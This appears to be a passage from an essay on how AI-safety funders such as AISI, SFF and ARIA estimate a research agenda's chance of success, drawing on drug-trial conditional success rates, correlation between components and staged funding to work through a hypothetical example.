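The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a fund called the Alignment Project with a coalition of companies, philanthropists and other public bodies. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, reviewers first ask whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team and the requested resources are likely to deliver. Feasibility and delivery both affect the chance of success, but they overlap, since an unrealistic budget counts against a proposal under either criterion. Turning the two into probabilities and multiplying them would therefore count some doubts twice. AISI doesn't describe doing this, and its guidance contains no scores for components or probability for the whole project. Each funder in the coalition may use its own criteria in the final round.

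The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* separate how important the results would be if the project succeeded from how likely it is to succeed. To judge that likelihood, the foundation asks whether the problem is tractable in general and whether this team can carry out the work. A single estimate such as 50% tends to blur these two questions. The foundation keeps them separate, though it puts them in words rather than numbers.

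Another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, uses numerical estimates of marginal utility rather than probabilities. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how twelve evaluators advised the donor Jaan Tallinn. They drew up marginal utility functions, which show how much good an extra dollar would do at each level of funding, and adjusted them after discussion. Software turned these into recommendations totaling $34.33 million. The fund publishes the dollar amounts, broken down by group of evaluators, but not component scores or chances of success.

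A recommended dollar amount combines several judgements. One group of evaluators recommended $12,000 for PIBBSS, a research organisation, while another recommended about $1 million. The groups may have disagreed about whether its work would succeed, how much success would be worth, or how much more money it could use.

It is less clear how Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, judges a project's chances. Coefficient Giving invites short expressions of interest in AI governance work, which its partner Good Ventures or any of more than 20 other donors might fund. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research grouped the work by topic, such as adversarial machine learning. Its staff may or may not estimate probabilities when they assess a proposal, and saying that they multiply them would be a guess.

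### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded something close to a conjunctive agenda. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let an autonomous AI agent act only within agreed safety limits, with mathematical evidence that it was doing so. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, divided the work into three technical areas, each aimed at a claim that sceptics make:

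- Scaffolding, meaning the languages and software for modelling the world and checking proofs, would answer the claim that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world.
- Machine learning would answer the claim that, even with such a specification, training an AI system that provably meets it wouldn't be competitive.
- Applications would answer the claim that, even if such systems existed, nobody would use them.

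Each "even if" assumes that the earlier work has succeeded, so the sceptics' claims already have the form the chain rule needs. A reviewer could have assigned a conditional probability to each one and multiplied the probabilities together. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, gives no such probabilities for its parts or for the whole.

Only the programme's largest payoff required success in all three areas. Dalrymple, who directed the programme at the time, expected success in any one area to make the programme worthwhile, and success in all three to show a viable path to safe transformative AI. A funder would need to value these outcomes separately.

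ARIA also changed the order of the work after feedback. It had planned to consult potential users last, but it moved a first round of applications work to second place so that users could influence the requirements early. If the last component in a chain looks doubtful, testing it early can save the cost of everything before it.

Then AI progress outpaced the plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why ARIA cancelled the main phase of the machine-learning work shortly before applications closed. He had thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team. He also expected many of the capabilities the team would have developed to arrive soon without ARIA's help. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to the software tools.

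So ARIA stopped paying for a component partly because its chance of success had gone up. A funder cares about how much the grant raises that chance. Suppose that in 2024 the machine-learning component had a 40% chance of success without the grant and 60% with it, and that by late 2025 those figures were 85% and 90%. The grant's contribution would have fallen from 20 percentage points to 5.

Faster AI progress hurt the applications area. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than a general chat service, partly on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page reports that faster progress falsified this hypothesis. ARIA dropped the next phase of work on physical systems such as power grids and turned the area towards cybersecurity. Rapid progress therefore made one component unnecessary to fund and removed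 part of the case for another, although a reviewer in 2024 who had listed it as a shared cause might easily have assumed that it would help every component.

Ammann's revised plan has two technical areas, tools and applications. It defines success more narrowly, as convincing demonstrations on important systems by the end of 2027 and a toolkit that makes them possible. Any estimate of the 2024 programme's chance of success would therefore be for a different list of technical areas and a different outcome.

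### Why drug developers can multiply

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials and then a regulator's review. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II is usually the first real test of whether the drug works, and Phase III is larger and more expensive. *Clinical Development Success Rates 2006-2015* (2016), from the biotechnology trade association BIO, followed 7,455 drug programmes and calculated the share that passed each stage. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives later figures from the data company Citeline.

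| Stage | Share that passed, 2006–2015 | Share that passed, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 63.2% | 47% |
| Phase II | 30.7% | 28% |
| Phase III | 58.1% | 55% |
| Regulatory review | 85.3% | 92% |
| **Product: chance of approval from Phase I** | 9.6% | 6.7% |

BIO describes the overall chance as "simply a multiplication" of the four rates. These rates are already conditional, like those in Kaufman's conversion funnel, so multiplying them doesn't assume that the stages are independent. For example, the Phase II rate covers only drugs that passed Phase I. If 1,000 drugs enter Phase I and their results match the later column, about 470 go on to Phase II, 132 to Phase III and 72 to the regulator, and 67 win approval. Each stage's rate is one of these numbers divided by the one before it, so when we multiply the rates, the intermediate numbers cancel, leaving 67 out of 1,000.

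The cancelling works however strongly the stages are correlated. Suppose half of 1,000 drugs rest on sound biology and have a 90% chance of passing each of two phases, while the others have a 10% chance each time. In the first phase, 450 sound drugs and 50 unsound ones pass, a success rate of 50%. In the second, 405 of those sound drugs and 5 of the unsound ones pass, a success rate of 410 out of 500, or 82%. Multiplying the two rates gives 41%, exactly the share of drugs that passed both phases. The 82% already reflects the shared cause, so nobody has to identify it or estimate its strength.

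Conditional rates also help in judging a new method. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled*, reports that drugs developed with AI at smaller companies recently had a 75% success rate in Phase I, well above the rate for comparable drugs developed without it. Their Phase II success rate was about the same as for other drugs, but it should have been lower if AI were only helping weak drugs pass Phase I. Replacing 47% with 75% in the later column would raise the chance of approval from 6.7% to 10.6%. However, the group of AI-enabled drugs is still small, with too few Phase III results to analyse, and industry-wide success rates were unchanged from the year before.

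The drug figures also have weaknesses. BIO recorded 3,582 outcomes for Phase I and 3,862 for Phase II, so these can't all be the same drugs. The product of the phase rates describes a hypothetical group of drugs that meets each phase's rate for that decade, and it can mislead when rates are changing. According to Norstella, the Phase I rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in the latest three years of its data. Some large companies may also leave failed Phase I programmes unreported, which would make the rate look too high. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) avoids relying on separate phase rates by comparing the number of drugs entering Phase I with the number approved.

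The average also hides large differences between diseases. In BIO's data, drugs for blood disorders that entered Phase I had a 26.1% chance of approval, compared with 5.1% for cancer drugs. Someone assessing a cancer drug should start from the cancer rates, but alignment funders have no such categories to choose from.

### Correlated drugs

Financial models of many drugs often assume that the projects are independent, an assumption that isn't needed to multiply the stages of a single drug. The economist Andrew Lo has studied "megafunds", which would raise money by selling bonds and shares and spread it over many drug projects. In *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects*, Lo and Siah point out that projects are rarely independent in practice, because drugs that act on the body in similar ways tend to succeed or fail together. They simulated a fund that starts with 23 early-stage drugs,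 whose results depend partly on a shared factor and partly on chance specific to each drug.

Even with decades of trial records, the finance researchers had to assume a value for the correlation between drugs, since a literature search found no historical estimates. They used 0.20 and then tested other values. A reviewer of an alignment agenda shouldn't expect to find a published estimate either.

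Correlation made the megafund less attractive, although the fund still looked promising when correlation was moderate. *Applications of Portfolio Theory to Accelerating Biomedical Innovation* (Kumar, Lo and colleagues, 2024) lists low correlation between programmes among the factors that make early drug development cheaper to finance. Low correlation may be getting harder to achieve. *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects* (Conter and Ion, 2025) finds that drug programmes increasingly pursue the same biological targets, which makes their approvals more correlated.

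Positive correlation usually helps a conjunctive research agenda, which succeeds only if every part works. A drug fund, by contrast, earns money from each success. Correlation doesn't change its average number of successes, but it makes very good and very bad results more common. With ten projects at 50% each, the fund can expect five successes either way. But the chance that all ten fail is 0.1% if they are independent and 17% under the earlier shared-cause model, which is a serious risk for the fund's lenders.

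A funder can benefit from correlation between the parts of one agenda, which makes that agenda more likely to succeed, and still be hurt by correlation between agendas, which makes all the agendas in its portfolio more likely to fail together.

### What a grant adds

Correlation also affects which component a funder should support. Suppose the deception agenda's full payoff is $20 million, as before, and a grant could improve only one of its five components.

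| What the grant does | Rise in the component's marginal probability | Rise in the chance that all five work | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent components: raises one from 50% to 60% | 10 points | 0.6 points | $125,000 |
| Shared cause: raises one from 90% to 100% if the problem is tractable | 5 points | 3.3 points | $656,000 |
| Shared cause: raises one from 10% to 30% if the problem isn't tractable | 10 points | 0.001 points | $200 |

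A funder who ranked grants by how much they improved a component's own chance would prefer the one worth $200 to the one worth $656,000. The $200 grant makes a component more likely to work in a world where the other four almost certainly fail. The gain from improving a component is:

P(the other components work) × the rise in this component's chance, given that the others work

If the components are independent, the other four all work 6.25% of the time, so a 10-point improvement in the remaining one adds 0.6 points to the agenda's chance of success. In the shared-cause model, the other four all work 32.8% of the time, nearly always because the problem is tractable, so a 10-point improvement in the tractable case adds 3.3 points. Funders can ask applicants how much the grant would raise the remaining part's chance of working if everything else in the plan worked.

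Sometimes a funder can influence the shared cause. Money may help a group recruit an excellent research lead, though it can't change how neural networks work. Suppose each component has a 90% chance of working with such a person and 10% without, and a grant raises the chance of recruiting one from 50% to 60%. The chance that all five components work then rises by 5.9 points, from 29.5% to 35.4%. No improvement to a single component could add that much, because even making one certain to work would raise the overall chance only to 32.8%.

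### Scoring the deception agenda again

The original reviewer gave each of the five components 50%, multiplied, and got 3.1%. A more careful procedure takes eight steps. (All the numbers are invented.)

1. Name the shared causes before scoring anything. The reviewer decides that the most important one is whether networks' computations break up into separate, meaningful pieces, and gives it 50%.

2. Estimate each component given the shared cause and the components before it. If networks do break up in this way, the reviewer gives the reading tool 90%, the theorem 60%, the detector 90%, the training method 70% and the speed-up 80%, which multiply to 27.2%. If they don't, the reviewer puts the chance that all five work at 1 in 1,000. The total is 13.7%.

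3. Try another order. Starting from the speed-up and working backwards, still assuming that networks break up into pieces, the reviewer writes 60%, 60%, 80%, 60% and 95%. These multiply to only 16.4%, so something is wrong. The reviewer realises that the theorem requires complete descriptions, which take longer to compute, and lowers the speed-up in the original list from 80% to 60%. In the reversed list, the training method goes up from 60% to 75%, because a speed-up would let the group run many more training experiments. Both lists now give about 20%, and the total falls to 10.3%.

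4. Allow for missing parts and other routes. Supposing that all five components work exactly as described, the reviewer gives the payoff a 75% chance, since the parts may not work together or the plan may lack something. If any component fails, the reviewer gives the payoff a 1% chance. The total is now 8.6%.

5. Get a separate direct estimate. A second reviewer, who knows the field but hasn't seen the other numbers, considers how many of 100 comparable agendas would deliver their full payoff, and answers 20.

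6. Reconcile the two estimates by looking for reasons, without simply averaging them. It turns out that the second reviewer had counted a useful detector without a theorem as a success. With the definition corrected, the answer drops to 12. The second reviewer also argues that AI systems are getting good at finding faster algorithms, which persuades the original reviewer to raise the speed-up from 60% to 70%. The staged estimate goes up to 9.8%.

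7. Report a range, and identify the number that drives it. If the chance that networks break up into pieces were 30%, the total would be 6.3%, and if it were 70%, the total would be 13.4%. The reviewers report "about 10%, and reasonably anywhere from 6% to 13%", and name the shared cause as the main uncertainty.

8. Revise the estimates when a part succeeds or fails. The reviewers give the tool a 20% chance if networks don't break up into pieces, which makes its overall chance 55%. If the tool works, the probability that networks do break up rises from 50% to 82%, and the agenda's chance of success rises to 17%. If it fails, that probability falls to 11%. A second team proposing a replacement tool should then get about 28%, even if the reviewers think it every bit as good as the first team.

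At a 9.8% chance of success, a $2 million grant for a $20 million payoff almost exactly breaks even, so the estimate doesn't settle whether to fund the agenda. But the procedure does identify the question to investigate, which is whether networks break up into pieces. If somebody could find that out first, and the funder paid for the agenda only if they did, the expected net gain would be about $860,000 before the cost of finding out.

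A funder can get some of the same benefit by paying in stages. Suppose the reading tool costs $400,000 and the other four components cost $1.6 million. The funder pays for the tool first and funds the rest only if it works. The tool has a 55% chance of working, and if it does, the agenda's expected value rises to $3.4 million. After subtracting the costs, the expected gain is about $600,000, compared with roughly nothing for committing the full $2 million at the start. This assumes that building the tool first doesn't make the group miss its deadline.

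Some funding arrangements already depend on progress. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, subject to reports on milestones. ARIA planned to start software developers on a small project to work out what was needed, and to make a much larger award only if that project succeeded. Neither funder needs a probability estimate to run such a scheme, but a written one would help them decide in advance which results should end the funding.

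### Objections to scoring

The 9.8% figure looks far more precise than it is, since it comes from about ten guesses. Rounding it to "about 10%" helps a little. Writing the guesses down is still useful because other people can check them. The second reviewer found a mismatch in definitions that had nearly doubled one of the estimates. A funder who refuses to write numbers still has to decide how much money to give, and that decision implies a view of the project's chances that nobody can inspect. But the scores are too rough to settle close calls, so a funder shouldn't prefer an agenda scored at 10% to one scored at 8% on those scores alone.

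The time reviewers would need is easier to measure. AISI received more than 800 applications in the Alignment Project's first round, shortlisted 101 and chose 60. Its guidance allowed one week between the application deadline and the first-stage results. If the full procedure took two reviewers three hours each, scoring 800 applications would take 4,800 hours, and scoring only the shortlist would take about 600. Most funders don't need to score even the whole shortlist this way, because many projects are useful in proportion to how much they complete. The procedure is worthwhile only for expensive proposals whose main benefit depends on several parts all working.

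Applicants will also learn to exploit any published scoring method. If funders multiply the components' probabilities, an applicant can merge the two hardest components, leave one out or define success so weakly that it is almost guaranteed. In the cancelled phase of Safeguarded AI, ARIA asked applicants to propose the first version of their own technical milestones, which the programme team would then refine with the winner. This is sensible because applicants know the work best, but it gives them an incentive to propose easy milestones.

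Funders can reduce the problem by having reviewers list the components and by allowing more for missing parts when an applicant's list looks suspiciously short. They can also ask applicants which component is most likely to fail, and give credit for a good answer.

Any applicant whose component probabilities multiply to a low figure can claim that a shared cause makes the figure too pessimistic. But if success in the first component makes the others much more likely, failure should make them much less likely. A funder can therefore offer a grant that ends if the first component fails, which an applicant who believes in a strong shared cause should be willing to accept. Claiming after such a failure that the components are independent would contradict the applicant's original case for funding.

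The most serious objection to this procedure is that nobody has shown it produces more accurate estimates than an experienced funder's judgement. Each of the eight steps guards against a known mistake, but also gives reviewers a chance to adjust the answer towards what they already wanted. Recording the direct estimate before the discussion at least gives them something to compare with the result.

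Funders could start recording how often projects pass each stage now, much as the drug industry does. If AISI recorded how many of its 60 projects reached their first main milestone, and how many of *those* reached the second, it would have conditional success rates without anybody having to imagine that an earlier stage had succeeded. The rates would be rough. If 30 of the 60 projects reached the first milestone, the margin of error on that rate would be about 13 percentage points either way, and the second rate would be based on just 30 projects. The rates would also mix easy projects with hard ones, as the drug figures do. But reviewers who now write 50% for lack of anything better could start from these rates instead.
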